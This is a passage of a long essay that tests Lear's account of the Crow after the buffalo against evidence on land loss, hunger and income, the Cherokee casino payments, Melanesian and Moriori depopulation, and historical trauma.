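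This is hard on Sitting Bull, whose situation was different. The Crow could ally with the army against a stronger enemy, but for the Sioux in 1876 the army was the stronger enemy, and it had come partly because whites wanted the gold in the Black Hills. Listening to others, as the chickadee does, would have shown him this. He also changed course in 1881, surrendering because his followers were cold and hungry, and reportedly said that the Indians he had seen living at the agencies were "neither wolf nor dog". The wording comes from a 1923 book by the novelist Hamlin Garland, and the Montana Office of Public Instruction warns that translators sometimes edited or summarized such speeches. If he said it, he saw the loss of a way of life as clearly as Plenty Coups did.

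For most of his last decade, Sitting Bull acted in rather similar ways to Plenty Coups. He farmed on the reservation, and in 1888 he went to Washington with a delegation that opposed the government's terms for buying Sioux land. Historians disagree about how much he believed in the Ghost Dance. Indian police killed him in December 1890 while trying to arrest him.

### What the Crow kept

The Crow lost most of their land, according to acreages the United States Supreme Court gave in *Montana v. United States* (1981). The treaty of 1851 recognized about 38.5 million acres as Crow territory. The treaty of 1868 left a reservation of roughly 8 million acres, and later acts of Congress cut this to slightly under 2.3 million, about 6 percent of the 1851 territory and 29 percent of the 1868 reservation. Some popular accounts credit Plenty Coups with keeping 80 percent of the original land, which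 is wrong by either measure.

Even inside the present boundaries, the Crow do not own all the land. By the time of the case, non-Indians owned about 28 percent of the reservation, largely because dividing it into individual plots had allowed people to sell. The United States held about 69 percent in trust for the tribe or its members. The court ruled against the tribe, finding that Montana owned the bed of the Bighorn River and that the tribe could not stop non-members from hunting and fishing on reservation land that non-members owned.

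Still, the Crow have a large reservation in their own country, while the government moved many other peoples far from theirs. The simplest explanation other than Plenty Coups's policy is that the army needed the Crow. They were also lucky to share an enemy with the army. American Heritage's *Most Underrated Indian Leader* points out that they had been fighting the Sioux long before Custer arrived. But the army had little need of them once it had beaten the Sioux, and the reservation lost more than 5 million acres after that, so gratitude evidently didn't protect much. The campaigns of the 1910s came when the Crow had no military value left, so they are better evidence for the policy, particularly the schooling and the lawyers.

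The alliance looks even less decisive when the Crow are compared with neighbouring peoples. The Eastern Shoshone fought beside the Crow under General Crook in 1876, but two years later the government settled the Northern Arapaho, old enemies of the Shoshone, on the Shoshone reservation. The Northern Cheyenne fought against the army in 1876. After a forced removal and many deaths, they got a reservation in 1884, next to the Crow's but much smaller. With so few cases, nobody can say how much land Plenty Coups saved. According to Taylor, Lear takes the outcome to show that the chief's hope was an example of courage. Lear's case would be safer if it rested on what Plenty Coups could know at the time. Fighting the United States was hopeless, and he would have been right to think so even if Congress had later taken all the Crow's land.

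Critics could still say the policy was just accommodation. A hopeful leader and a merely compliant one can look identical on any given day, since both send children to school and sign the papers. The difference shows when the government wants something that would damage the people. Plenty Coups opposed land cessions over several decades. He accepted grazing leases that paid for farm equipment, but he wanted cattlemen who did not pay removed from the reservation. A merely compliant chief would have had little reason to resist in these ways. But Plenty Coups also sent police after Sword Bearer, and the young men in that camp probably saw very little difference between his policy and compliance.

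Chokr asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow. An outsider can't answer by counting how many old customs remain, because the Crow have a say in what being Crow requires. But the question is still meaningful. Mervyn Tano of the International Institute for Indigenous Resource Management recommends Lear to people who plan tribal workforce programmes. He describes a tribal water specialist who does excellent work, knows the tribe's history and joins in its ceremonies. Tano thinks that even this person does not know how to take on the ideals that should go with the role. If Tano is right, the Crow have found new work but are still short of shared standards for doing it well as Crow.

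### Counting coups in Chicago

In a passage of *Radical Hope* that Dreyfus singles out, Lear wrote that the Crow would need "a new Crow poet". This poet would use the Crow past, without nostalgia or imitation, to find new ways to live. The work of the curator Nina Sanders was the closest to this that Lear later saw.

Sanders's exhibition at the Field Museum had a companion show at the University of Chicago's Neubauer Collegium, which Lear directed. The museum's Native American collection began with the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893, when anthropologists believed they were salvaging the remains of dying civilizations. UChicago News' *Exhibition upends traditional representations of Native American cultures* describes how Sanders set 21 war shields that the museum had never displayed beside painting, fashion and music by living Crow artists. She wanted visitors to see that Native Americans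 have a present and a future. The Neubauer Collegium's *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors* dates the opening to March 12, 2020, when Crow dancers, drummers, elders and riders paraded across the campus.

At the ceremony after this parade, a tribal leader told Sanders she had counted coups. In the University of Notre Dame interview, Lear says he had been trying to understand exactly this when he wrote the book, and that he could not have understood it in advance. He believes Plenty Coups would have recognized it had he lived to see it. This fits radical hope very well, because nobody could have described beforehand how the old concept would come back into use.

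Lear had helped to start the project and his institute was the host, so he is not a neutral witness. We also can't tell from one leader's remark how widely the Crow now use the idea in this way. And the wait lasted a century, so most of the people who needed the hope in the 1880s died without learning what they had been hoping for.

Sanders credits Crow survival to women, who seldom appear in Lear's story. She told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Native American women shape how museums frame Indigenous culture*, that the women of her community had "managed to keep our community together in moments of devastation". If she is right, some Crow standards for living well stayed in use throughout, and the warriors' idea of a coup came back to a people who had never entirely lost their sense of what was worth doing.

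## What the end of the buffalo did to health and income

People who lose their food supply will be miserable whether or not their idea of courage still applies to anything. Hunger and poverty alone could explain nearly all of the Crow's misery, so it makes sense to consider them before attributing that misery to the loss of Crow concepts, as a reader of Lear might. Hungry mothers lose babies, hungry children grow up small and sickly, and men whose trade has vanished have little to hand on to their sons. Poor communities also tend to have more illness and early death, including those that never had warrior customs like the Crow's.

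The economists Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2024) tested much of this argument in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* by comparing Native nations that had lived off the buffalo, or bison, with nations that never had. The slaughter was quick enough that the nations could be compared before and after it. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a way to make commercial leather from buffalo hides. Hide hunters then flooded the Plains, and by 1883 the herds were gone. Feir and colleagues describe people eating horses, mules, spoiled food and old clothing, and gathering buffalo bones to sell for fertilizer.

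A nation counts as exposed to the slaughter if its territory overlapped the buffalo's range in 1870 and buffalo was one of its main foods. The second condition excludes peoples like the Mandan, who lived among the herds but mostly farmed. This leaves 23 exposed nations to compare with 106 that never relied on buffalo. Most of the comparison nations had also lost land and self-government, so the difference between the groups should mainly reflect what losing the buffalo added to the effects of conquest.

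### Height and child deaths

The first evidence is height, which depends heavily on what children eat. Around the 1890s, a team under the anthropologist Franz Boas measured thousands of Native people across North America, and the economists use nearly 9,000 of these records. Among people born before the slaughter, those from bison nations were about 2.7 cm taller than the others. Among people born after 1886, when even stored pemmican (dried meat mixed with fat and berries) would have run out, the bison nations had lost roughly all of this advantage. Their heights had fallen by 1.8 to 2.9 cm relative to the other nations, depending on the ages and controls used. Each year of growing up without buffalo reduced a person's height by about 0.45 cm.

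This method assumes that heights in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They roughly did among people born before 1871, which supports the assumption. A bigger worry is that Boas could measure only survivors, so the true loss was larger if the smallest children had already died.

The 1900 census recorded how many children each woman had borne and how many were still alive. Among mothers born after the slaughter began, the share of children surviving was 15.5 percentage points lower in the bison nations than in other nations, after adjusting for age, geography and colonial history (the published abstract rounds this to 16). Women in the bison nations did not make up for the deaths by having more children. This comparison is weaker than the one for height because it has no data from before the slaughter, so it relies on the adjustments to make the two groups comparable.

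Loss of meaning seems to add little to the explanation here. Hunger is a more obvious cause of harm to babies than their mothers' despair, though despair might contribute. Hunger also explains why people who spent more of their childhood without buffalo ended up shorter.

### Work and income

In 1900, men from bison nations were 19 percentage points less likely than other Native men to report an occupation. The gap was about as large among men born after 1871, most of whom had been children when the herds disappeared. So the damage to work, at least, reached beyond the men who had trained as hunters and lived as adults under the old way of life.

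Between 1945 and 2019, Native people on the reservations of former bison nations had incomes about 22 percent lower than those on other reservations, and the gap did not narrow. It came to about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars, when the average income across all reservations was under $12,000. (The estimate is 0.247 on a logarithmic scale, so reading it as 25 percent slightly overstates the gap. The figure of 28 percent, still in circulation, comes from a working paper, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022).)

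Feir and colleagues tested other explanations for why these reservations are poorer. The gap hardly moved when they adjusted in turn for the quality of farmland, damage from the Dust Bowl of the 1930s and the division of reservation land under the Dawes Act. Adjusting for colonial history made the most difference. This included the dates of railways and land cessions, the density of white settlement and whether the government had forced separate bands to share a reservation. The gap then shrank by about a third, to 0.17, and was only marginally significant. Some of the apparent effect of losing the buffalo may therefore be due to how settlers arrived.

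They also reject differences in self-governance as an explanation, because adjusting for them reduced the gap only from 0.247 to 0.225. But their measure of self-governance is crude. It records whether a nation had a constitution under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, and whether it had later signed agreements to run its own health service or other federal programmes. Two nations with the same paperwork could have very different amounts of control. And because the comparison nations had also mostly lost their self-government, the study can show that the bison nations did worse than other peoples who had suffered that loss, but not how much the loss hurt all of them.

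### Why people did not recover

When an industry disappears, economists expect people to learn new trades or move away. Both were difficult for Native Americans, who generally needed a government agent's permission to leave the reservation until at least 1924. The Bureau of Indian Affairs helped pay for farming but little else. A man who wanted to do other work needed a loan, and banks were slow to open in what had been buffalo country.

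Feir and colleagues think this shortage of credit turned a sudden loss into permanent poverty. By 1930 men from bison nations were about as likely as other Native men to work in agriculture, but 11 percentage points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction. Bison nations that had been nearer to a bank in 1870 had more of their men working in these industries.

The evidence linking banks to present-day income is weaker. Bison nations that were farther from a bank in 1870 are poorer now, but the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and not even at that level once the economists control for population density. The evidence on migration also complicates the credit explanation. In the 1980s, counties with bison reservations and more banks tended to gain Native residents, so credit may have done more to make a place worth staying in than to help people leave.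 The study's evidence that the damage lasted is much stronger than its evidence that a lack of credit was the reason.

In a draft five years earlier, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019) gave a different explanation. They found that bison nations with some experience of growing crops had made up as much as 90 percent of the income loss by 2000, and attributed this to skills those nations already had and the Bureau would support. A smaller initial loss does not explain the recovery, because height and child deaths had been affected about as badly in these nations as in the other bison nations.

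This result is a problem for the view that the trauma of the slaughter itself kept people poor, since similar early suffering should then have left similar damage. It is less of a problem for Lear's account. A people who had always grown corn as well as hunted still had something they knew how to do well, and could perhaps still tell a good farmer from a bad one. But farming gave them both an income and a standard to live by, and the data do not separate the effects of the two.

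### Fast loss, slow loss and a result that disappeared

The 2019 draft also compared bison nations that lost the herds gradually, over as much as 140 years, with those that lost them in ten or twenty years. In 2000, incomes in the nations with a gradual loss were about 20 percent lower than in nations that had never relied on the buffalo, and incomes in the nations with a rapid loss were about 40 percent lower. Children born after a rapid loss were 5 to 9 cm shorter, relative to earlier generations, than children in the nations with a gradual loss. About 5 percent fewer children survived in the nations with a rapid loss.

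The draft's height figures call for caution because they are much larger than the published estimates and their size depends on how one classifies the branches of the Sioux and Ojibwe. The main text of the published paper compares the buffalo nations only with nations that never relied on the buffalo, so it doesn't test fast loss against slow loss. Even if the draft's numbers are right, they don't favour either theory, because a slow decline gives people time to find both other food and other things to admire.

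The draft also reported that, in death records for 1988, Native suicide rates were higher in former bison nations, particularly those that had lost the herds rapidly. Differences in deaths from homicide, alcohol and diabetes were not statistically significant. Feir and colleagues called such findings "only suggestive" and offered them as possible signs of historical trauma, the hypothesis that mass harm damages the health of later generations. The evidence is thin because it covers a single year of deaths in small populations. The difference between rapid and gradual loss was also significant only in the reservation figures, not in the county figures. The main text of the published paper contains no analysis of suicide, so it can't be cited as evidence of a link between the slaughter and suicide today.

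### Money for the Eastern Cherokee

If poverty causes most of the harm, money should undo some of it. The best test comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who did not live by the buffalo. In 1996 they opened a casino on their land in western North Carolina and began paying every member a share of the profits, regardless of age or employment. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash-transfer studies, puts the payments at about $6,000 a year.

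By chance, psychiatric researchers were already studying children in the area. *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (Costello, Compton and colleagues, 2003) drew on yearly assessments of 1,420 children, starting in 1993, when they were 9 to 13 years old. A quarter were American Indian and most of the others were white. The casino helped the researchers study an old dispute, which Jane Costello described to Duke Health (2003). Poor people have more mental illness, but poverty might cause the illness or the illness might cause the poverty. The Cherokee families' income had not risen because their health had improved, so if their children got better after 1996, the money was a likely reason.

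According to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, a review of such schemes, the average symptom score of children whose families left poverty fell from 4.28 to 2.90, about the level of children who had never been poor. Scores stayed high among children whose families received the payments but remained poor. The change was mostly in behaviour. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder became less common, but anxiety and depression did not. Parents also seemed to spend more time with their children and supervise them more closely, which may be how the money helped.

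The gains persisted when the children grew up. *Association of family income supplements in adolescence* (Costello, Erkanli and colleagues, 2010) followed them into early adulthood. Those whose families had received the payments had fewer psychiatric disorders, especially alcohol and cannabis problems, and the effect was strongest in the youngest group, who had lived with the extra income longest. There was still no difference in depression. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* followed them to age 30, when the recipients reported fewer symptoms of both anxiety and depression.

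*Parents' incomes and children's outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues) found that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households about one more year of education by age 21. It also cut the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. The money did not lengthen schooling for children who had not been poor to begin with. The payments had no measurable effect on whether mothers and fathers were in the labour force. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) reported large improvements in the children's emotional health and personality, including a rise in conscientiousness of a quarter of a standard deviation.

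These are big effects for a few thousand dollars a year, and they came without restoring an old way of life. This strengthens the case that much of the distress in poor Native communities comes from being poor.

The early results on depression complicate this. Mood is probably a better sign of lost purpose than defiance or drinking, and for years the money had no measurable effect on it. But children are an odd group in which to look for lost purpose, and the results at age 30 suggest that the benefit was slow to appear.

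A more serious difficulty is that the Cherokee tribe owned the casino, so its members gained more than cash. *Impacts of casinos on key pathways to health*, a study of gaming tribes in California, notes that the federal government legalized such casinos so that tribes could fund their own governments, build infrastructure and employ their members. A community with a casino therefore tends to gain both income and self-government. Children whose families stayed poor belonged to the same self-governing community and did not get better, so a stronger tribal government was evidently not enough on its own. It could still have been necessary, and a government cheque of the same size, sent to people with no say in the scheme, might have done less good.

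Income can also give a family some control of its own. Parents who worry less about bills can turn down a night shift and be home when their children are, and they may have more time for politics. Richer people vote more, and *Show Them the Money* (Holbein, Akee and colleagues) uses the Cherokee payments to test whether the money itself is the reason.

Neither group of researchers measured meaning. Boas's team recorded people's heights but didn't ask whether they still knew what a good life was, and psychiatric interviews with children don't ask this either. The bison study comes closest to the Crow case, but the Plains peoples lost their food and their way of life at the same time. Hunger is enough to explain the early deaths and stunted growth. The cause of the poverty that followed is harder to identify, because people who see no point in the available work may also stay poor, and an income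 figure from 1970 doesn't show why people were poor.

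## Whether conquered peoples died of despair

The physician and anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers believed that a people could die out largely because its members had lost interest in life. In *The Psychological Factor* (1922), he made this argument about Melanesia, the islands of the south-west Pacific from New Guinea to Fiji, where the population was falling so fast that he expected some islands to lose all their people. Other writers blamed new diseases, alcohol, firearms and badly ventilated houses. Rivers accepted most of these as immediate causes, but thought they killed so many people only because the islanders no longer cared much about living.

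Some of his evidence is weak, though his figures on births are much better. Long-term European residents told him that islanders with a trivial illness would say they were going to die, and then die within a day or two. He also had no doubt that people who believed themselves bewitched could die in hours or days. He reasoned that if a belief could kill someone who wanted to live, any infection could kill someone who did not.

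### Births on Simbo

In 1908 Rivers spent several months on Simbo, a small island in the western Solomons that Europeans called Eddystone. The British had recently suppressed head-hunting there. The islanders had needed heads as offerings to ancestral ghosts when they built a chief's house or a new canoe, or buried a chief. A raid lasted a few weeks but took years to prepare. Men built new canoes, with rites and feasts at each stage, and the feasts gave people a reason to grow more food and breed more pigs. Rivers thought that by stopping the raids, officials had also removed the reason for most of this activity. Lear makes a very similar argument about the Crow, but Rivers claimed to have found a result that could be counted.

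The islanders remembered their family trees in great detail, and Rivers used them to reconstruct three generations of marriages covering nearly the whole island.

| Generation on Simbo | Marriages | Children | Children per marriage | Childless marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generations before 1908 | 207 | 447 | 2.2 | 19.4% |
| One generation before | 295 | 379 | 1.3 | 46.1% |
| Marrying around 1908 | Still incomplete | 72 | Under 1 | 52.7% |

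Rivers warned that the figures in the last row would improve as young couples had more children. On Vella Lavella, a larger island nearby, he had only samples, but the trend was similar.

A fall in births can empty an island without any rise in deaths. If each generation is 0.8 times the size of the one before, a thousand people are followed by 800, then 640, then 512, so the population roughly halves in three generations even if nobody dies early. Simbo's decline was steeper. A couple needs two children to replace itself, and couples in Simbo's middle generation averaged 1.3, so the next generation could be at most about 0.64 times as large. At that rate, the population halves in less than two generations.

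Rivers attributed the fall in births on Simbo to despair mainly by ruling out other causes. He found no record of a severe epidemic there. Tuberculosis and dysentery did not seem especially active, few people had left to work on plantations, and alcohol was little known. No white missionary had ever lived on the island, and people still wore their own dress and built their own houses. But he noticed how little interest they took in life. Throughout Melanesia people knew ways of preventing or ending a pregnancy, and he reports them asking why they should have children "only to work for the white man".

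Rivers also pointed to exceptions. Numbers had held up where islanders kept Europeans out, and were recovering where people had taken up Christianity with enthusiasm. A man of Makura, a Christian island in the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu), had married about seventy years earlier and had nine grandchildren and fourteen great-grandchildren. A man of Vulua, on the island of Santo in the same group, had fifteen grandchildren, but all three of his great-grandchildren were in childless marriages. Rivers concluded that any absorbing interest, old or new, would sustain a people. He suggested that officials could have persuaded the Solomon Islanders to offer pigs' heads instead of human ones, and to hold canoe races so that men still had a reason to build canoes. He added that such changes had to grow out of the islanders' own institutions and have their consent.

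### The reply from disease

The American physician S. M. Lambert, who ran health campaigns across the Pacific in the 1920s and 1930s, blamed introduced disease rather than a broken spirit in *The depopulation of Pacific races* (1934). Later research shows how many people such diseases could kill. The Australian National University's *New data reveals impact of contact with Pacific nations* (2022) reports that the main island of Tonga lost 70 to 86 percent of its people after European contact. Fiji lost more than a fifth of its indigenous people in four months of 1875. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, used mathematical models to argue that first-contact epidemics were so deadly because the islands had been isolated from the infections of larger populations. If they are right, the deaths can be explained without supposing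 that islanders had a weak will to live.

Not every reported collapse was real, however. Many nineteenth-century scholars had thought the peoples of Polynesia were doomed. The demographer Norma McArthur went back to missionary letters and registers of births and deaths there. She observes in *Island populations of the Pacific* that writers had offered plenty of reasons for the supposed declines, but few had asked whether all the declines had happened.

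Epidemics don't explain Rivers's main finding on Simbo, that half the marriages were childless. In his chapter *Population Decline in Island Melanesia* (2020), the geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith argues that sexually transmitted infections, mainly gonorrhoea, caused miscarriages, stillbirths and sterility on both islands. Gonorrhoea often causes no symptoms in a woman even while it scars her fallopian tubes. Rivers knew that venereal disease was present on Simbo but thought it had done little harm, and he could easily have missed this kind of damage.

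His own figures fit sterility fairly well. Among couples with children, the older generation had about 2.7 per marriage and the middle one about 2.4, so most of the fall came from couples who had none rather than from couples who had fewer. Despair less obviously explains why so many couples would have no children while their neighbours had nearly as many as before, since people who see no future for their children might well stop at one or two.

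The dates also fit poorly with Rivers's explanation. Britain declared its protectorate over these islands in 1893 and suppressed the raids over roughly the next decade, so many couples in the middle generation must have passed childbearing age before head-hunting ended. Bayliss-Smith thinks the decline probably started before 1850 and sped up in the 1880s and 1890s. Traders and whalers were visiting the islands by then, but officials had not yet banned anything.

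How the decline ended is also evidence about its cause. In *Population Change, Social Reproduction and Local Understandings of Fertility in Melanesia*, Ulijaszek summarizes an earlier reconstruction by Bayliss-Smith, in which Simbo's population recovered only in the middle of the twentieth century, largely because health programmes reduced deaths, and without a return to head-hunting. On the island of New Ireland, to the north-west, gonorrhoea had made many women sterile. After doctors treated the population with penicillin, the sterility disappeared among younger women, which would not be expected if its cause had been a lack of interest in life.

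Ontong Java, a Polynesian atoll in the Solomons, followed a similar course. The anthropologist Ian Hogbin wrote in 1930 that disease was worse there because of a state of mind that "acquiesces in extinction". Bayliss-Smith finds that introduced infections, particularly malaria, are largely enough to explain the deaths. The population reached its lowest point in 1939. Epidemics became less common after the war, malaria control followed in the 1960s, and by 1986 the number of residents was approaching its nineteenth-century level.

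Rivers's exceptions may have a similar explanation. Districts that kept Europeans out probably also kept out some of their diseases, and Christian islands may have had missionary medicine and different sexual habits. Rivers himself reported that at Vulua, neighbours blamed the childlessness on venereal disease that labourers had brought back from Queensland.

In a University of Cambridge article, Bayliss-Smith suggests that Rivers held on to the psychological explanation because his wartime patients influenced how he remembered Simbo, and he came to see the islanders as victims of something like shell shock. Bayliss-Smith also says Rivers "almost completely overlooked disease". That is too harsh, since the 1922 chapter discusses measles, dysentery and tuberculosis at some length, but Rivers did underrate the disease that mattered most on Simbo.

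The historian Judith Bennett partly defends Rivers. According to Rachel Smith's review of *The Ethnographic Experiment*, a 2014 volume edited by Hviding and Berg, Bennett values the way he connected body, mind and society, and suspects that suggestion played a bigger part in illness than people who separate mind from body recognise. She could be right about illness, but gonorrhoea better explains the fall in births on Simbo. Almost no medical records exist to confirm this, and some couples may still have avoided having children for the reason they gave Rivers, though he does not say how many.

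### The Moriori after 1835

Moriori elders, unlike the people of Simbo, left their own account of why their people died. Moriori are the indigenous people of Rēkohu, the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. In late 1835, about 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes arrived from the North Island and began to take possession of the land. A Moriori council debated whether to fight and decided to keep an old law, attributed to an ancestor called Nunuku, that forbade killing.

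In 1862 Moriori elders sent George Grey, the governor of New Zealand, a record listing about 1,660 people who had been alive in 1835. Roughly a hundred of them had survived. By the elders' count, the invaders had killed more than 200, and more than 1,300 others had died of despair.

The elders had known these people, and nobody alive now is in a better position to say what it was like. But their count attributes nearly every death to killing or despair, and almost none to disease. Sealers and whalers had been bringing infections to the islands since before the invasion, and these must have killed some of the people on the list. The elders may have used the word "despair" for a decline caused by infection, hunger and grief together.

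The survivors were also slaves. Their captors forbade them to marry each other, put them to hard labour and made them defile their own sacred places. The ban on marriage would have reduced their numbers steeply, but it can't explain the whole decline. About 1,400 Moriori survived the killings. If 3 percent of them had died each year, which is plausible for people without modern medicine, and no children had been born, about 600 would have been left in 1862. A fall to a hundred would require a death rate of 9 or 10 percent a year for more than a quarter of a century. So Moriori were dying at about three times an ordinary rate long after the massacres. Slavery and disease could have caused this, and despair could have made both more deadly. We can't tell from the numbers how much each contributed.

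Moriori survived. Resident magistrates ended the slavery in the 1860s, and in 2021 the New Zealand parliament passed an act settling Moriori claims against the Crown.

### The Taíno under forced labour

Most of the surviving testimony about the Taíno of Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, comes from a Spaniard, Bartolomé de las Casas. He arrived in 1502, held Indian labourers himself, and later became a priest and the best-known critic of the conquest. In his history of the Indies, he describes how the colonists sent husbands to dig for gold and kept wives on distant farms for eight months or more at a time. He says that when the couples met again, they were too exhausted and dejected to have children, and that overworked and underfed mothers had no milk, so their babies died. He also wrote that some Taíno took their own lives.

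Las Casas was trying to persuade the Spanish crown to act, and his totals are unreliable. He put the original population of Hispaniola at over three million. In *Return to Hispaniola* (2003), the demographer Massimo Livi Bacci thinks a few hundred thousand is more likely. His evidence includes the amount of gold the Taíno could have mined and the number of communities the Spanish found.

The most useful document is a Spanish count from 1514, made to distribute labourers among the colonists. It records about 26,000 people, with fewer than one child for each woman. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic reached the island at the end of 1518, after the Taíno had already lost most of their population. Some historians suspect earlier outbreaks, perhaps of influenza, but the evidence is disputed. Livi Bacci attributes much of the decline to forced labour, which took people away from their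 food crops and split up families. War and massacre also killed many people, including a large number of chiefs at Jaragua in 1503.

This agrees well with what Las Casas said about couples and babies, even though his total was probably several times too high. But in his account dejection always comes with exhaustion and hunger. The Taíno stopped having children because the colonists were working them to death and keeping husbands and wives apart, not because they had been thinking about the end of their culture. Many people in the Caribbean today identify as Taíno and object to books that call their ancestors extinct.

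### Captivity at Wybalenna

Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. Colonists killed hundreds of them, mostly during the war of the 1820s. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, working for the colonial government, persuaded or forced most of the remaining people to leave. From 1833 the government held them at Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island in Bass Strait. About 200 people passed through it, and 47 were left when the government closed it in 1847.

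Most of the exiles who died had pneumonia, influenza or tuberculosis. The government had crowded them into damp buildings with poor water, conditions that help such diseases spread. People at the time, however, often said the exiles had pined away. Charles Darwin, in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), quotes an observer who blamed the deaths partly on the change of food but more on banishment and the "depression of spirits" it caused. The exiles did have good reason to grieve, and could see the Tasmanian mainland on a clear day.

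They also acted on their own behalf. In 1846 Walter George Arthur and other residents petitioned Queen Victoria against the return of a commandant who had treated them badly. They described themselves as a free people who had made an agreement with the colonial government and kept their side of it.

Other Aboriginal women lived elsewhere in Bass Strait with European sealers, many of whom had abducted them. These women had also lost their country and most of the life they grew up with, but a number of them raised children and their families grew. The comparison is rough because the women had different partners and exposure to disease, but it suggests that conditions at Wybalenna did more damage than exile alone. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from these island families, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna and had eleven children.

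### The idea of a dying race

The claim that conquered peoples died of despair needs scrutiny because it was convenient for their conquerors. If a people was dying out by itself, nobody had to stop killing them or give back their land. Patrick Brantlinger's *Dark Vanishings* (2003) traces this idea through more than a century of British and American writing, in which writers mourned peoples who were still alive and often attributed their disappearance to a law of nature or to those peoples' own savagery. Russell McGregor's *Imagined Destinies* (1997) shows that in Australia, officials who expected Aboriginal people to die out saw their task as making the last years comfortable, which did not require schools, wages or land rights.

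Rivers rejected the theory that Melanesians were already declining through faults in their own culture, and pointed out that one writer blamed polygamy while admitting that few people practised it. He held officials and missionaries responsible for banning customs they didn't understand. But he also called the fall in births "racial suicide", which makes the islanders the cause of their own disappearance, and he cleared Europeans in Melanesia of any deliberate wish to destroy. The anthropologist Alexandra Widmer finds that early twentieth-century research on the decline went on treating Melanesians as a fixed racial category, even though scholars of the period were debating how far environment or culture formed a race.

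Conquered peoples also did much that doesn't fit the picture of people waiting to die. Ulijaszek reports Chris Gosden's work on the western part of New Britain, an island off New Guinea, where the population fell sharply in the 1880s and 1890s. The survivors moved into new villages and took up new crops and tools.

None of this shows that the testimony is false. When the Moriori elders told the governor that their people were dying of despair, they were accusing their captors, not excusing them, and asking for freedom and land. Las Casas wanted the crown to end forced labour, and he described the dejection as part of his case against the colonists. The dying-race idea became an excuse through the further claim that despair came from the nature of the people, so that nobody had caused it or could prevent it. One can reject that claim and still believe that people despaired and that some of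 them died sooner because of it.

### How despair could kill

In *"Voodoo" Death* (1942), the physiologist Walter Cannon considered whether such deaths are physically possible, using reports by doctors, missionaries and travellers of people who died after a curse. He proposed that extreme, lasting fear keeps the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or run, fully active. In his account, blood vessels stay constricted, fluid leaks out of the blood, and blood pressure eventually falls so low that the heart fails, much as in a badly wounded soldier. Cannon also noted that the victims often stopped eating and drinking, and that their families withdrew from them and began to mourn.

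Doctors now accept that acute stress can disturb the heart, sometimes fatally. But Cannon had not examined any of the people he wrote about, and few of the stories rule out poison or infection. The psychiatrist Harry Eastwell, who worked in northern Australia, argued in 1982 that supposed victims of sorcery there had died of dehydration, because relatives who thought them doomed stopped giving them water.

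Cannon's mechanism also seems wrong for despair, because it depends on terror. The psychologist John Leach describes a closer fit in *"Give-up-itis" Revisited* (2018). Prisoners of war used "give-up-itis" for men who stopped caring and died within days, apparently without a sufficient physical cause. In Leach's five stages, people withdraw from company, become apathetic, lose the will to start anything, stop responding even to pain or hunger, and finally die. He suggests that a situation with no apparent escape disrupts a dopamine-dependent circuit between the front of the brain and deeper structures, which normally turns intentions into actions. His hypothesis is based on survivors' accounts. Most of the people in those accounts were also starving or ill, and nobody could run an experiment to separate the causes.

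Even if Cannon and Leach are both right, they explain only how a person might die within hours or days. Simbo's population declined over generations, largely because fewer children were born, and the Moriori died over more than twenty-five years.

Despair more plausibly did harm because people stopped doing ordinary things, such as caring for the sick. Someone with measles may live if another person brings food and water, and dejected or exhausted neighbours bring less of both. Epidemics could also damage morale, so despair might result from disease as well as worsen it. *Pacific island societies destabilised by infectious diseases* reports that leaders died at much higher rates than other people in Fiji in 1875 and Samoa in 1918. The survivors then had to recover without many of the people who would normally have led them.

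In all of these cases people were also facing new infections, hunger, forced labour or captivity, so none of them shows that despair can destroy a healthy, well-fed and free population. Despair could still reduce births in such a population, because couples can decide against having children even when they are healthy and well fed. Rivers had the right kind of evidence to test this, but many couples on the island it came from probably wanted children and could not have them.

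## How the loss reaches people born after it

The islanders Rivers met on Simbo had themselves lived the way of life they lost. Their great-grandchildren do not remember the old way of life, and neither does a Lakota teenager today. Yet in many places the suffering has continued past the generation that lived through the change. In parts of the Arctic, suicide rose mainly among young people who had grown up after their families moved into settlements. Historical trauma, the hypothesis that mass harm done to a people damages the health of later generations, is the most influential attempt to explain why the suffering continues.

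Maria Yellow Horse Brave Heart, a Lakota clinical social worker, and Lemyra DeBruyn, a medical anthropologist, gave an early clinical account of how the loss reaches later generations in *The American Indian Holocaust* (1998). Each had worked in Native mental health for over twenty years. They argued that the high rates of suicide, homicide, domestic violence and alcoholism in Native communities come mainly from trauma and from grief that people have never been able to resolve.

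People normally get through a death with the help of a funeral and neighbours who accept that they are grieving. The Lakota had little of this after December 1890, when American soldiers killed Lakota families at Wounded Knee and the dead were buried in a mass grave. The government prohibited mourning ceremonies, and white Americans thought Indians too stoic to grieve. American custom also does not recognise grief for a language or a herd of animals. On this account, the first generation had post-traumatic stress disorder, and their descendants inherited the unfinished mourning.

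Brave Heart and DeBruyn relied heavily on psychiatric writing about the children of Holocaust survivors, who reportedly had nightmares about the Holocaust, felt guilty and tried to protect their parents. Brave Heart and DeBruyn saw the same things in Native people. A fifteen-year-old Pueblo girl in crisis said she couldn't burden her parents, who had suffered so much at boarding school. A Lakota person training to lead grief workshops described a dream in which people were shooting Indians in the Black Hills again.

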